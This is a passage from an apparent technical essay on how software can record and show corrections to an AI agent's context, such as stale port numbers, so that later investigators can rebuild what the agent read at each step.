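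If that notice goes only to the user, the model may be confused when the user replies to it. If the model reads it too, the old number is back in the context. Sharing the notice is probably better with a model such as GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, which lost nothing from a single explicit change. The program could give a small model a version of the notice without the old number.

A stale claim should be kept and marked with the period when it was valid, rather than replaced. For example, the log might record that a service used port 8080 from step 3 to step 12 and port 9090 from step 12 onwards. The program can then show the agent only the current entry when it needs to connect, and both entries when someone asks why a test succeeded at step 9. This is more reliable than asking a small model to pick the latest of several values, since ordinary code can compare step numbers.

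Commercial services already separate the stored history from what the model reads, although they don't use this separation to correct errors. OpenAI says that with its "current_turn" setting, a program can keep sending old reasoning while the service leaves it out of the model's context. When a conversation moves to a Claude model that can't read another model's thinking blocks, Anthropic's service drops the blocks for that request but doesn't change the stored messages. The blocks become readable again if the conversation moves back. Developers can also get a list of the dropped blocks.

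Such a list would be just as important for corrections, because an investigator needs to know which version the agent had read when it acted at step 20, not only the original and the newest version. If the log records when each correction took effect, a program can rebuild the context for any step. Anthropic's session tracing records what every agent did and why, but a trace of actions isn't enough if the text the agent acted on has since changed.

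The program also has to build the corrected text identically each time. If it words a notice differently between requests, the beginning of the prompt changes and the service has to process the rest again. Manus gives the same warning about the code that converts a program's data into text for the model. If the wording stays the same, the corrected version requires extra processing only when somebody adds a correction.

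Keeping a full log is risky because, along with honest mistakes, it preserves passwords, personal details and malicious instructions, which a developer sometimes has to delete everywhere. The log should then at least record that something is missing and who removed it. A log that only the developer can read helps with an investigation but doesn't help a user who was given the wrong port.

On Claude Fable 5.2, this arrangement conflicts with the check on earlier text, because the service treats a corrected line like any other changed line, regardless of what the developer has recorded elsewhere. A developer can still use the corrected view by leaving out the reasoning that came after the error. For a small mistake late in a long run, losing that reasoning may do more harm than a visible correction would.
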